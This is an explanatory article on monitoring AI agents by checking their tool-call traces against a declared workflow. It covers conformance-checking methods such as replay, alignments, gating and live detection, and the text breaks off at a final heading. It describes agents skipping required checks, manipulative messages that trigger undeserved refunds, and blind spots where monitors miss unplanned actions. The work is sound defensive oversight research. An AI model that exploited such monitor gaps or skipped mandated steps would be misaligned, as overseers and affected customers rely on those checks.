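# Checking AI agents' actions against a declared workflow: step by step or after the fact

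## What does it mean to check an agent against a declared workflow?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions to complete a task. The developer supplies tools, which are named functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model picks a tool and fills in its arguments, and this action is known as a tool call. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next tool. Checking an agent against a declared workflow means comparing its sequence of tool calls with a statement, written in advance, of which sequences are acceptable.

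Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a paper that introduces a language for writing such statements, record the tool call at step *i* as

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$$

where $n_i$ is the name of the tool, $a_i$ the arguments and $r_i$ the result that came back. One execution of a task from start to finish is a run, and the ordered record of its calls, $\langle c_0, \dots, c_{n-1} \rangle$, is the trace. While the run is still going only the first part of the trace exists, and that part is a prefix. Definitions differ a little at the edges: *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts the user's messages and the agent's replies as part of the trace too. Neither definition includes the model's internal reasoning. A checker that works on traces therefore has the agent's actions and their data to go on, and no direct view of why the agent took them.

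Checking compares the agent's trace with a workflow model, a formal statement of which sequences of steps may occur. The model can be a set of rules or a graph, with boxes for the steps and arrows for the permitted order. A deviation is a point where the trace contains a step the model does not allow at that point, or lacks a step the model requires.

### The refund example

To handle a refund, for example, an online shop's customer-service agent must identify the customer (I), look up the order (L), check that it is eligible (E), refund the money (R) and notify the customer (N), in that order. This workflow model can be drawn as a graph with a single path, I → L → E → R → N, or written as rules such as "no R unless E has come before it" and "an N must eventually follow every R".

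In the faulty run, the agent does I, L, R, N and skips the eligibility check (E). We can also say that it issued the refund (R) too early, which is a more useful description for anyone who wants to intervene. After I and L, nothing is wrong yet, because the agent may still do E. The run deviates from the workflow when the agent calls the refund without having done the check.

Suppose the customer was eligible all along. The faulty run then ends in the same state as a correct one, with the right amount refunded to the right customer and one email sent, so nobody could find the fault by looking at the shop's database afterwards. *MANTRA* (2026), which describes a method for building compliance tests for agents, argues for testing the calls themselves because the final state cannot show whether the agent followed the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez give a similar case in which two runs of an agent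 answer the same question about a code base. One run searches the files and reads them, while the other produces the identical answer from the model's memory without opening any. They argue that in many settings the procedure is part of being correct, and that a clinical triage agent that skips a required contraindication check has failed even if its recommendation is right. A refund agent that skips E does the shop no harm when the customer is eligible, but it will pay ineligible customers just as readily.

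### Where the method comes from

The comparison predates AI agents and comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs how organisations actually work from the logs of their business software. This software typically records each step as an event, with the activity, the case it belonged to (such as one insurance claim or one purchase order), and often the time and the person responsible. A case is what agent developers call a run. Conformance checking is the branch of process mining that compares these records with a prescribed procedure and locates the differences.

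Much of the motive for conformance checking came from auditing. *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, by Rozinat and van der Aalst, opens with the demand for better auditing created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 American law that followed the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Typical rules came from company finance. *Auditing 2.0*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, mentions a rule that every purchase order above one million euros needs two checks, and the "four-eyes" principle, which bars one person from carrying out two sensitive steps, such as requesting a payment and approving it. Auditors had typically tested such rules on a small sample of cases, but with complete logs, software could test every case.

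Van der Aalst and de Medeiros give an early example, very similar to the refund agent, in *Process Mining and Security*. Their web shop processes an order only after the customer has entered delivery and payment details and then a password. In one of their test records, the customer checks out and the order is processed with no password step. They stepped this record through the process diagram event by event, a technique called replay, and the replay got stuck exactly where the password step should have been. They said the same procedure would also work in real time.

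Applying this to agents is mostly a matter of mapping their logs to cases and events. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP, treats a whole conversation with an agent as one case and each tool execution as an event, so that ordinary process-mining software can read the logs. The researchers built a simulated coffee shop staffed by four agents and collected 371 cases from a workshop. When they compared the cases with the specification, they found that an ordering agent had left out the step for calculating the total and a barista agent had skipped its estimate of preparation time. In one group of similar orders, 13 cases included the time estimate and 4 did not. The workshop deliberately induced some failures, so these numbers don't show how often agents skip steps in real use. They do illustrate that the same software, given much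 the same request, may follow the procedure on one occasion and not on the next, which matters for agents in particular.

### Four moments at which to check

Van der Aalst's *Challenges in Business Process Analysis* describes process analysis as ranging from verifying models at design time to monitoring processes as they run. For an agent, it helps to separate four moments when checking can happen, because they differ in what anyone can still do about a faulty run.

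The earliest time to check is before the run starts. Some agents write out a plan before they act, and a checker can compare the plan with the workflow model. If the plan reads I, L, R, N, the checker rejects it before any money moves. However, the agent may not follow its plan. It may plan all five steps, then go straight to the refund once it has the order details, so a run can be faulty even if its plan passed the check.

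Gating means checking each proposed tool call before it runs and refusing it if necessary. Unlike a plan check, it examines the call the agent is about to make. In the version that Elkoussy and Perez built, the software appends the proposed call to the prefix, tests the result against the rules, and lets the call run only if it does not definitively break any rule that software can enforce at that stage. They also allow milder responses, such as a warning. In the faulty run, the prefix is I, L and the proposed call is R. That breaks the rule "no R unless E has come before it", so the gate blocks the call and no money moves.

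Live detection checks each step just after it happens, while the run continues. The alarm comes one step later than with gating, so by the time it flags a refund, the payment has gone out. Someone can still halt the run before the customer gets a confirmation, or try to reverse the payment. Live detection is much more useful where harm builds up over many steps. If an agent is working through forty refunds in a single run, an alarm after the first can let someone stop the other thirty-nine.

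The last moment is the after-the-fact audit, which examines traces and other records once the run is over. The audit finds that E is missing, and it can search every other run for the same omission, which may tell the shop that the problem is a habit of the agent and not an accident. It can lead to a corrected agent or a claim for the money. It cannot stop this refund. In exchange it has the complete trace, and some rules need that. Take "after every R, an N must follow at some point": while the run is unfinished, the notification might still come, so no gate can establish a breach. Elkoussy and Perez leave rules of this sort to the check on the finished trace. (Theorists call them liveness properties, as opposed to safety properties, which forbid something outright.)

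So only a plan check or a gate can catch the omission before the money moves, and a plan check can do so only if the omission is already visible in the plan.

An auditor who warns people while a process is running becomes partly involved in it, and van der Aalst and colleagues ask whether she can still assess it independently afterwards. For agents, the corresponding question is whether the gate and the audit should use the same rules. Elkoussy and Perez favour a single set because, they argue, separate sets would diverge. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but a mistake in a shared rule gets past both the gate and the audit.

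### Three kinds of unintended action

An unintended action is one that the person responsible for the agent did not want. It may be a step that the workflow model forbids, an allowed step taken with wrong data, or an allowed step that serves a purpose nobody wanted.

In the faulty run I, L, R, N, the agent takes a forbidden step by issuing the refund without first checking eligibility. This is the easiest case for every method described so far, because the tool names and their order are enough to detect the error.

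Suppose instead that the agent does I, L, E, R, N, but refunds 900 euros on a 90-euro order, or sends the money to another customer's card. A checker that reads only tool names would find no violation, because the steps are in the right order. Much conformance checking began with similarly limited data. Rozinat and van der Aalst, for example, used only two attributes of each event, the case and the activity. Alizadeh, Lu and colleagues observe in *Linking Data and Process Perspectives for Conformance Analysis* that existing approaches tended to check either how people used data or which process steps they took, but not both.

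The remedy is to write rules that refer to data. Checking the rule "The refund may not exceed the order total" requires the result of L and the arguments of R, both of which are in the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* distinguishes policies that software can decide using only the current call from policies that depend on data established earlier in the trace. The refund limit is of the second kind. With this rule, the 900-euro refund is a forbidden step. Whether an action counts as "forbidden" or "allowed with wrong data" therefore depends on what the author of the workflow model wrote into the rules.

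It is harder to check whether an agent's actions serve the workflow's purpose. Suppose a customer who has received a parcel tells the agent that it never arrived. The agent identifies the customer, looks up the order, finds that lost parcels are eligible for a refund, refunds the correct amount to the correct card and sends the notification. Every call is in order and every argument matches the records, but the customer was not owed a refund. Vu and colleagues describe a similar risk in their coffee shop, where manipulative messages could induce the customer-service agent to grant undeserved refunds, and they hold that nobody could detect this without access to the agent's reasoning. That may be too strong, since a courier's delivery record would show that the claim was false. But that record is not in the trace unless a step of the workflow fetches it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using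 LLM Agents* also acknowledges that its structural checks cannot decide policies that depend on the meaning of free text.

### Why "conforming" and "intended" are different claims

Checking an agent against a declared workflow shows whether the trace of a run conforms to a document, which is different from whether the run was what a person intended. The two agree only as far as the document captures what that person wanted. Rozinat and van der Aalst found both conforming runs that were not intended and intended runs that did not conform.

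A run can conform to a specification and still be unwanted, as a test of a formal specification for messages between a supplier and its customers showed. The researchers wrote five message sequences that should be valid and eight that should not, and ran all thirteen against the specification. Each sequence received a fitness score, where 1.0 means that the specification can reproduce it completely. The five good sequences scored 1.0 and seven of the bad ones scored less. The eighth bad sequence also scored 1.0, even though the supplier sends another response to the original order after the customer has asked for a change, when only responses to the change should follow. The specification was meant to exclude this sequence but allowed it because of some intermediate states in the way it was constructed.

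The opposite case comes from a Dutch town hall. Its staff handled complaints in a workflow system that was supposed to enforce the procedure, so every case should have complied. In one complaints procedure, only 51% of 35 cases did. The people responsible explained that users sometimes had to re-edit a case they had already completed or jump to another task, and the system administrator then changed the case by hand. All of these deviations were deliberate. In the town hall's building-permit procedure, 80% of 407 cases complied. The main cause of deviations there was an accidental configuration error rather than misconduct. It let a step go ahead when only three of the four required parallel branches were ready.

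The same thing can happen to the refund agent. A manager might decide to refund a loyal customer whose return window closed yesterday, and tell the agent to skip the eligibility check. The trace is I, L, R, N, the same as in the faulty run, but this time it is what the shop wants. A gate that refuses the refund has applied the workflow model correctly but raised a false alarm.

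## How does an audit compare a finished run with the workflow?

An auditor with the complete trace of a run can compare it with the workflow model in two main ways. Token-based replay follows the trace through a diagram of the workflow and counts each step that the diagram does not allow at that point. Alignment finds the allowed run closest to the trace and lists the differences. Both give a fitness score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

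### Replaying the trace through a Petri net

Replay needs a diagram that tracks how far a run has got. Process miners mostly use a Petri net, which has boxes for the steps, circles between the boxes, and arrows connecting the two. Tokens, drawn as black dots in the circles, mark the run's current state. A step may happen when every circle with an arrow into its box holds a token. When the step happens, it removes one token from each of those circles and adds one to each circle its box's arrows lead to. A box with two outgoing arrows therefore starts two parallel branches.

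The refund workflow has no parallel branches. Its net is a line of five boxes (I, L, E, R and N) alternating with six circles. A run starts with one token in the first circle, each step moves the token to the next circle, and a correct run ends with the token in the last circle.

Rozinat and van der Aalst take the steps of a trace in order and keep four counts:

- *p*, the tokens produced, including the one that starts the run;
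- *c*, the tokens consumed, including the one that replay removes from the last circle at the end;
- *m*, the missing tokens, which replay has to create because the trace contains a step that the net does not yet permit;
- *r*, the remaining tokens, which no step has used by the end.

Creating the missing token lets replay carry on past a deviation and look for others. The fitness of the trace is

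$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{c}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r}{p}\right)$$

The first half of the formula lowers the score for steps that happened too early, and the second half lowers it for steps that the workflow was still waiting for. For the faulty run I, L, R, N the counts develop like this:

| Event | *p* | *c* | *m* | Where the tokens are afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
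| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | before I |
| I | 2 | 1 | 0 | before L |
| L | 3 | 2 | 0 | before E |
| R | 4 | 3 | 1 | before E, and before N |
| N | 5 | 4 | 1 | before E, and in the last circle |
| End | 5 | 5 | 1 | before E |

One token remains, so *r* = 1, and the fitness is ½(1 − 1/5) + ½(1 − 1/5) = 0.8. The tokens' positions are more informative than the score because they show which step was skipped. The missing token belonged just before R and the remaining one is still before E, so the refund went ahead and the check never happened. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) also describes using missing and remaining tokens to locate skipped activities.

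Replay is a poor measure of how much a run left out. If the agent had gone straight from I to N, it would have skipped three steps, but replay would still count one missing token and one remaining token. The score would fall to 0.67, but only because a shorter run moves fewer tokens. Rozinat and van der Aalst accept this, reasoning that a single missing link in the model could cause a gap of any length.

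### Finding the closest permitted run

An alignment pairs the trace with a complete run that the workflow model allows. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, build alignments from three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, the same step appears in both the trace and the model's run. A log move is a step that appears only in the trace, and a model move is a step that appears only in the model's run. Under the standard scoring, a synchronous move scores 0 and each of the other two scores 1. The best alignment has the lowest total.

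For the faulty run it is:

| Trace | I | L | – | R | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | I | L | E | R | N |

This alignment has one model move, on E, so it costs 1. Another alignment could treat R as a log move and then add E and R as model moves, but it would cost 3 and describe the run less plausibly.

Software finds the optimal alignment by solving a shortest-path problem, as Schuster and Kolhof (2021) explain in *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation*. In the refund example, the search crosses a grid from (0, 0) to (4, 5), where the first coordinate is the number of trace steps dealt with so far and the second is the number of model steps. Moving along one axis adds 1 to the path's length. Moving diagonally adds nothing, but is allowed only where the trace and the model have the same next step. The shortest path goes diagonally through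 I and L to (2, 2), moves along the model axis past E to (2, 3), which adds 1, and then goes diagonally through R and N. Most tools use the A* algorithm, which estimates the remaining distance from each position so that it doesn't have to explore every path.

To turn the cost into a score, van der Aalst and colleagues divide it by the worst possible cost, in which the trace and the model never move together, and subtract the result from 1. Here the worst case is four log moves for the trace plus five model moves for the shortest permitted run, so the fitness is 1 − 1/(4 + 5) ≈ 0.89. The 0.8 from replay measures the same fault in different units, so the higher score here isn't a more lenient verdict.

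The method treats every run as finished. If an agent had so far done only I and L, it would count three model moves for steps the agent may still take. Schuster and Kolhof use a relaxed version, called prefix-alignments, for unfinished runs.

### Why alignments replaced replay

Suppose the agent refunds and notifies the customer without a check, then makes the check and refunds and notifies the customer again. The trace is I, L, R, N, E, R, N. Replay creates one token so that the first R can happen. The original token is still before E, so the late check, the second refund and the second notification can follow without another created token. The counts are *p* = *c* = 8 and *m* = *r* = 1, which gives a fitness of 0.875, higher than that of the run that skipped the check and refunded the customer only once.

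Berti and van der Aalst (2020) call this problem token flooding in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*. Each created token can activate parts of the net that should be inactive, and further deviations then pass as normal steps. An alignment of the same trace needs two log moves, for the first refund and the first notification. Its fitness is 1 − 2/(7 + 5) ≈ 0.83, which correctly ranks this run below the one that only skipped the check, at 0.89.

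Replay also has trouble with silent steps, which a net may contain but a log never records. For example, if a silent step lets a run skip an optional step, replay has to guess whether the run took that shortcut. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding one silent step to a model can change the replay score. Replay has a similar problem when two steps in the net have the same name. An alignment search compares whole paths, so it can resolve these ambiguities by choosing the path with the lowest total penalty for mismatches.

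Alignments became the standard mainly for these reasons, but they take much more computation. The number of possible states grows very fast in parallel workflows. Eight steps that may happen in any order give 256 combinations of finished and unfinished steps. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) proves that computing alignments is PSPACE-complete for the class of Petri nets that process miners normally use, which means no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case. The running time grows only polynomially for nets without parallel branches, such as the refund workflow. Earlier work by Schwanen and van der Aalst found the same for workflows built from nested blocks (sequences, choices, parallel parts and loops) when each activity appears only once. This gives developers a reason to avoid workflows in which one generic tool, such as "search", fills many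 positions.

Berti and van der Aalst timed alignments and an improved form of replay on a log of 43,809 cases from the 2018 BPI Challenge, a process-mining contest. Alignments took 8,427 seconds on a laptop-class processor, about two hours and twenty minutes, while replay took 146 seconds. Alignments still seem practical for an after-the-fact audit, since they took only about a fifth of a second per case and an audit can run overnight. However, *I Will Survive* (2022), which proposes a method for checking processes as they run, reports that practitioners generally do not consider optimal alignments practical in real-life settings.

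The improved replay also removes surplus tokens. On a road-traffic log, this lowered the replay score from 0.816 to 0.791, the same as the alignment score. On another log, the score fell only from 0.863 to 0.862, compared with an alignment score of 0.839. Replay is still used where simple counting is an advantage. For example, *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) combines it with a technique for computing on encrypted data.

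### How a high score can hide a serious deviation

Rozinat and van der Aalst test their fitness measure on an invented insurance company whose workflow requires an expert's opinion on every high-value claim. Their log has 1,459 claims, 252 of them high-value, and 51 of those lack an expert's opinion. The fitness of the whole log is about 0.995, even though the company breaks the rule in about a fifth of the cases where it applies.

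The score is high because it counts all steps equally and most steps are fine. Alignments have the same weakness. If the online shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds and skips the eligibility check in ten of them, the alignment fitness of the log is 1 − 10/9,990, or about 0.999. Van der Aalst and colleagues report a model that fully fits only 455 of 1,391 cases but still scores 0.8, because the other cases share many steps with it.

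One response is to weight the costs, since, as Van der Aalst and colleagues point out, skipping a payment can have a far higher cost than skipping a minor check. If the shop sets the cost of skipping E at 10 and leaves everything else at 1, the faulty run costs 10 out of a possible 18, and its fitness drops from 0.89 to 0.44. Weights therefore help to rank individual runs, but the average over the 1,000 refunds is still 0.995. To find the ten faulty refunds, an auditor should search for every run in which E is a model move.

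Weights also affect which explanation the software picks, sometimes in unwanted ways. Take the trace I, L, R, E, N, where the agent checks eligibility after it has paid. With unit costs, two alignments each cost 2. One treats the check as missing before the refund and superfluous after it, and the other treats the refund as too early and then missing after the check. Once skipping E costs 10, the first alignment costs 11, so the software picks the second, which still costs only 2. The shop wanted to penalise refunds without a prior check, but its weight doesn't raise the cost of a late check. It would need to put a high cost on an out-of-place R as well. *History-based construction of alignments for conformance checking* notes more generally that people often set these costs by judgement, which is error-prone and can lead to inaccurate explanations.

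### Checking data along with the order of steps

Data-aware alignments add conditions on the data, so they can detect the 900-euro refund on a 90-euro order, which no weighting of steps can do. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) defines a guard as a true-or-false condition on data values, attached to an activity. The shop could attach its refund limit to R as a guard. Step R in the trace would still match the model, but the alignment would penalize it because the amount breaks the guard.

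The penalties also change. In the standard version, given in *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended Version)* (2022), a log move carries a penalty of 1, and a model move carries a penalty of 1 plus the number of data values the skipped step should have written.

Data can also reveal that a step is missing. Suppose that only refunds above 100 euros need a manager's approval between E and R. The agent does I, L, E, R, N for an order of 500 euros and refunds 500. A method that aligns the step names before checking the data finds a perfect match with the small-refund route, then reports two wrong values, the order total and the refund. A method that aligns names and data together can compare those two wrong values with one missing approval. If each deviation counts as 1, it reports the missing approval, which is almost certainly what happened.

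Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues found that checking in stages can mislead, then developed an algorithm for this kind of joint comparison in *Balanced multi-perspective checking of process conformance*. De Leoni and van der Aalst had earlier used integer linear programming, a general optimisation technique, to cover data, resources and time in *Aligning Event Logs and Process Models for Multi-Perspective Conformance Checking*. *CoCoMoT* (2021) uses SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once.

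### A model that allows everything

Loosening the model is an easy way to get perfect fitness. Rozinat and van der Aalst draw a "flower" model in which every activity may happen at any time, any number of times, so it fits every possible log. A flower model of the refund workflow would give both the faulty run and the run with two refunds a fitness of 1. A smaller change can hide a particular fault. When Rozinat and van der Aalst add a silent shortcut around the expert's opinion to their insurance model, all 51 deviations disappear and the log fits completely.

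Precision measures how much a model allows beyond what the log contains. Van der Aalst and colleagues define it, for a log of *n* events, as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\frac{|en_L(e)|}{|en_M(e)|}$$

For each event *e*, $en_M(e)$ is the set of steps that the model permits at that point, and $en_L(e)$ is the set of steps that some run in the log actually took after the same sequence of earlier steps. Before computing these sets, the method replaces each faulty trace with its closest permitted run, so that each event corresponds to a definite state of the model. If every refund follows I, L, E, R, N, the original workflow permits one step at each point and has a precision of 1, while the flower model permits five and has a precision of 0.2. In the paper's example, an overly general model has a fitness of 1 but a precision of only 0.41.

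Low precision is a reason to inspect the model, but it does not prove the model wrong. The extra behaviour may be a legitimate route for an exception that has not come up yet, and Rozinat and van der Aalst leave that judgement to someone who knows the business. For example, if a shop's model allows refunds as store credit, its precision is lower until a customer asks for one.

### Graphs forbid what they omit, rules allow it

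A Petri net describes complete runs, so any step it leaves out counts as a deviation. Under a rule-based model, a trace conforms if it breaks no rule, so steps that no rule mentions are allowed. The best-known language for such models in process mining is DECLARE, which provides templates such as "B may happen only after A" and "B must eventually follow A" and defines them exactly in temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time. The rules from the refund example, "no R unless E has come before it" and "an N must eventually follow every R", fit these two templates.

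The graph and the two rules can give different results when the agent does something unplanned. If an order lookup times out and the agent repeats it, the trace is I, L, L, E, R, N. This deviates from the graph but breaks neither rule, and the shop would want the retry to pass. If the agent refunds twice after a single check, the trace is I, L, E, R, R, N. This also deviates from the graph but breaks neither rule, because a check precedes both refunds and a notification follows both. The rules would catch the second refund only if someone thought to add "at most one R". They would also miss an agent that exports the customer list halfway through a refund, because no rule mentions exports.

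The graph shows that export only if the auditor keeps it in the trace. Rozinat and van der Aalst first remove all events that match no step in the model, which is reasonable when a log is full of system messages. In an agent's trace, the same filtering would delete the tool calls that nobody had planned for, so the run would score 1. An auditor of agents should keep these calls and count them as log moves.

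Alignments work for rules too. De Leoni, Maggi and van der Aalst (2015), in *An alignment-based framework to check the conformance of declarative process models*, extended them to DECLARE, and *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) covers rules that refer to data. The explanations can be less definite than with a graph. With only the two refund rules, the faulty run I, L, R, N can be repaired with one change, either by adding the check or by removing the refund. The graph allows only the first repair because it requires every run to include a refund, but removing the refund is the correct repair if the customer was not eligible.

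Rules usually suit an agent that may take many valid routes better than a graph does. Graphs can handle flexible order, since a compact Petri net with eight parallel steps covers all 40,320 possible orders. But agents also repeat calls, make extra lookups and recover from errors, and whoever draws the graph would have to include each of these possibilities in advance. A graph loose enough to permit them all starts to resemble the flower model. Rules can constrain the few steps that matter and leave the harmless ones free, but they also need a closed list of permitted tools, so that an unforeseen export still counts as a deviation. A graph is the safer choice where the procedure is short and fixed, as it is from the eligibility check to the payment.

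## How can deviations be found while the run is still going?

An ordinary alignment treats every run as finished, so a correct run can look faulty until its last step. Suppose the refund agent has correctly done I, L, E and R and is about to notify the customer. The alignment shows a missing N, and the fitness is 1 − 1/(4 + 5) ≈ 0.89. The finished faulty run I, L, R, N has the same score. An auditor can leave unfinished runs out of the log, but then she can't check them until they finish. *I Will Survive* points out that an analysis of past data can quickly lose its value when people need to act on a deviation promptly.

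### Reading events as they arrive

A live checker reads an event stream, a sequence of events with no fixed end. Each event gives at least a run identifier and the step taken. If two refund agents work at once, the stream might begin (1, I), (2, I), (1, L), (1, R), (2, L). The checker groups the events by run and checks a run again whenever it gains a step, so it can flag run 1 at the fourth event.

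The event (1, R) records a refund that the software has already carried out. Most of the methods below analyze such events, so they help find deviations sooner but do not prevent them. The same calculations would work on a proposed call, but researchers designed and tested these methods on steps already taken.

### Comparing the trace with the start of a permitted run

A prefix-alignment matches the trace so far with the beginning of a permitted run. The model's side may stop at any point from which the workflow can still finish, and moves carry the same penalties as in an ordinary alignment. The correct but unfinished run I, L, E, R therefore has a penalty of 0.

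When the agent issues the refund straight after the lookup, two explanations tie at a cost of 1. Either the agent skipped the check, which is a model move on E, or the refund did not belong there, which is a log move on R. The agent's next step breaks the tie:

| Trace so far | Cost if the check was skipped | Cost if the refund did not belong there |
|---|---|---|
| I, L, R | 1 | 1 |
| I, L, R, N | 1 | 2 |
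| I, L, R, E | 2 | 1 |

After N, the first explanation still involves only one deviation, because a notification fits after a refund. Under the second explanation, E is still due, so the notification counts as a second deviation. If the agent does a late check instead of N, that check is the next regular step under the second explanation but superfluous under the first.

So the alarm can come at R, but the diagnosis may have to wait. The alarm is final because any explanation of the longer trace contains an explanation of the shorter one, so the lowest cost can never fall as the trace grows. The diagnosis can still change. If the agent does the late check and then notifies the customer, the trace is I, L, R, E, N and both explanations cost 2, so they are tied again. *I Will Survive* notes that such ties occur but treats choosing between the explanations as out of scope.

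Someone who only wants to halt the run needn't wait, because both explanations point to the same refund. The remedy is to do the check late under one explanation and to reverse the payment under the other. The costs are a poor guide to which remedy is right, because the notification gives "skipped check" the lower cost but is no evidence that the customer was eligible.

Prefix-alignments also miss an omission at the end of a run. If the agent stops after I, L, E, R and never notifies the customer, the cost stays at 0 until someone declares the run finished and computes an ordinary alignment. Schuster and Kolhof leave open how to decide that a case is complete, which is a general problem in live process mining. This decision is probably easier for agents, because the software that runs an agent normally registers its final answer. It is harder to tell whether a run is complete when the agent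 is waiting for a customer's reply.

### Continuing the search instead of restarting it

During a live run, each event adds a column to the grid that the alignment search crosses. The search may end anywhere in the newest column because the path through the model doesn't have to be complete. A simple checker would restart from (0, 0) after every event. The method in *Online Process Monitoring Using Incremental State-Space Expansion* (Schuster and van Zelst, 2020) stores the positions already explored and continues from there.

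For the refund agent, the search has reached (2, 2) after I and L, at a cost of 0. The event R adds a third column. One path moves along the model axis past E to (2, 3) and then diagonally to (3, 4), while the other goes straight to (3, 2). Both cost 1. When N arrives, the first path continues diagonally to (4, 5) and its cost stays at 1. The algorithm does not need to reprocess I and L. Schuster and van Zelst prove that the result is still optimal, because new events extend the grid only at its edge and no path leads back from a new column to an old one, so earlier results stay valid.

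The main remaining computation is the A* algorithm's estimate of the distance still to go. Each new event moves the goal further away and makes the stored estimates obsolete. Schuster and van Zelst update an estimate only when the search reaches that position, which roughly halves the number of estimates computed.

The table compares the incremental method with an earlier approach that also computes prefix-alignments, using five real event logs. The earlier approach revises only the most recent part of its previous answer, up to a fixed window. A small window saves time, but the checker may keep an explanation that is no longer the best one after later events. With an unlimited window, the earlier approach starts from scratch at every event and always finds the best explanation. For each method, the table gives the number of runs that received a worse explanation than necessary and the average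 computing time for a whole run. The incremental method found the best explanation for every run.

| Log | Errors, window of 1 | Errors, window of 10 | Seconds, incremental | Seconds, from scratch | Seconds, window of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC 19 | 7 | 1 | 5.69 | 35.7 | 0.74 |
| Receipt | 8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sepsis | 59 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Hospital | 88 | 32 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
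| BPIC 19 | 318 | 90 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

Schuster and van Zelst conclude that their algorithm outperforms the approximations. It was more accurate, and on four of the five logs it also explored fewer positions than the window of 1, but the window of 1 was as fast or faster on every log. The test was simpler than real use because the researchers fed in one run after another and assumed unlimited memory.

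Schuster and Kolhof later ran the incremental method on a cluster of five machines, using streams with many overlapping runs, and added two shortcuts. If the model permits the new step next, the software adds a synchronous move and skips the search. If another run has already begun with the same steps, the software reuses the stored result. For a shop whose refunds almost all begin I, L, E, these shortcuts would cover most events. Together they clearly cut the computing time on all the logs tested, including one with 890 days of events, which the researchers replayed in ten minutes. Used alone, the first shortcut slowed the software on one log because it rarely applied there and the extra test took time.

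### Faster methods and what they lose

According to *I Will Survive*, however, prefix-alignments are too slow for most real-life streams, and researchers have developed faster methods. One, published by Burattin and colleagues in 2018, compares pairs of events with the ordering patterns in the model. In the faulty refund run, the step from L directly to R is not a permitted pattern, so the checker can raise an alarm without any search. It can also join a run already under way, and it reports how complete its information is and how much confidence its verdict deserves.

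According to Schuster and van Zelst, reducing the model to patterns makes deviations harder to explain and locate. Patterns between neighbouring steps can also miss deviations. If the shop allows a second lookup between the check and the refund, then L may come directly before R, and a checker that looked only at adjacent steps would pass I, L, R even though the check is missing. A related method uses hidden Markov models to estimate from the observed events where in the workflow a run probably stands. *I Will Survive* argues that both methods indicate that something is wrong with a run but make it hard to pinpoint what.

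*I Will Survive* proposes its own approximation, which keeps the step-by-step explanation. Before any run starts, the software simulates a large number of permitted runs and merges them into a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch. Each event then moves the run along the tree. When a step doesn't fit, the software keeps several explanations and gives each a decay time, a number of further events after which it discards that explanation. For an explanation created at event *i*, the decay time is

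$$\max\left(\lfloor(\bar{T}-i)\cdot f\rfloor,\; d_{min}\right)$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average length of the permitted runs, $f$ is 0.3 by default and $d_{min}$ is 3. Explanations from early in a long run last longer, on the assumption that early deviations are more costly. In the five-step refund workflow the minimum of 3 always applies. That is long enough to hold both explanations of the early refund until N arrives and favours one of them.

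The researchers compared this tree method with the window method, using a window of 1, on 22 combinations of log and model. In five of them, the window method produced nothing within an hour. In the other 17, the tree method took 3% to 28% of the window method's time, and in 12 of those its average cost was no more than 30% higher. In a separate stress test on simulated streams, the tree method took about 1 to 2.3 milliseconds per event.

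The tree of sample runs did badly on very permissive models. On a sample from a 2012 log with a model that allowed almost any order, it reported an average cost of 27.1 per run, against 0.3 for the window method. The model allowed far more runs than the 2,000 simulated ones could represent, so the software counted permitted steps as deviations. *I Will Survive* replies that checking against a model that allows almost anything has little value. That is fair when the whole model is loose, but a sensible workflow for an agent might leave lookups and retries free and require only the check before the refund. A tree of sample runs could then raise many false alarms over the harmless steps.

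Speed may also matter less when checking agents. A business can have thousands of processes open at once, but a language model often takes a second or more to choose a single call. For a short refund workflow without parallel branches, the checker should usually finish computing an exact prefix-alignment well before the agent's next step.

### Remembering many open runs

A live checker also needs memory for every open run. It can free memory by deleting runs that have been quiet for a while, but those runs may resume later. Suppose an agent has done I, L and E and then waits two days for a reply from the customer. If the checker deletes the run in the meantime, it treats the refund as the first step of a new run and raises a false alarm. Process miners call this the missing-prefix problem.

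Zaman, Hassani and van Dongen (2021), in *A Framework for Efficient Memory Utilization in Online Conformance Checking*, replace the forgotten part of a run with a short summary of the point it has reached in the model and the total penalty for deviations so far. They tested this on 13,087 loan applications at a Dutch financial institution, streamed in the order of their original timestamps. A modelling expert created the model after consulting the institution's staff. The data were difficult because only 17% of the cases with nine or more recorded steps conformed to the model.

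The first version kept only the most recent moves of each run, with a limit of five or fewer. With a limit of one move plus the summary, the checker still classified every run as conforming or deviating just as the version with unlimited memory did. With a limit of five, the deviation scores were identical too. The second version kept details for only 100 to 500 runs and reduced each of the others to a summary. Classification was still almost perfect, but the checker overstated how far many runs deviated. Across the versions, memory use fell by up to 80% on average.

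The checker can still tell whether a run has deviated, because a run that has deviated once stays deviant and the stored cost records that. However, a checker that keeps only the summary can't revise an earlier explanation. If it decides after I, L, R that the refund did not belong, and then keeps only that position and the cost of 1, it will treat the notification as a second deviation. Zaman and colleagues found a similar cause for their overstated costs. Their model contained two steps with the same name, and the checker had to choose between them before later events could show which was right. It then discarded the alternative.

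### Monitoring rules with four verdicts

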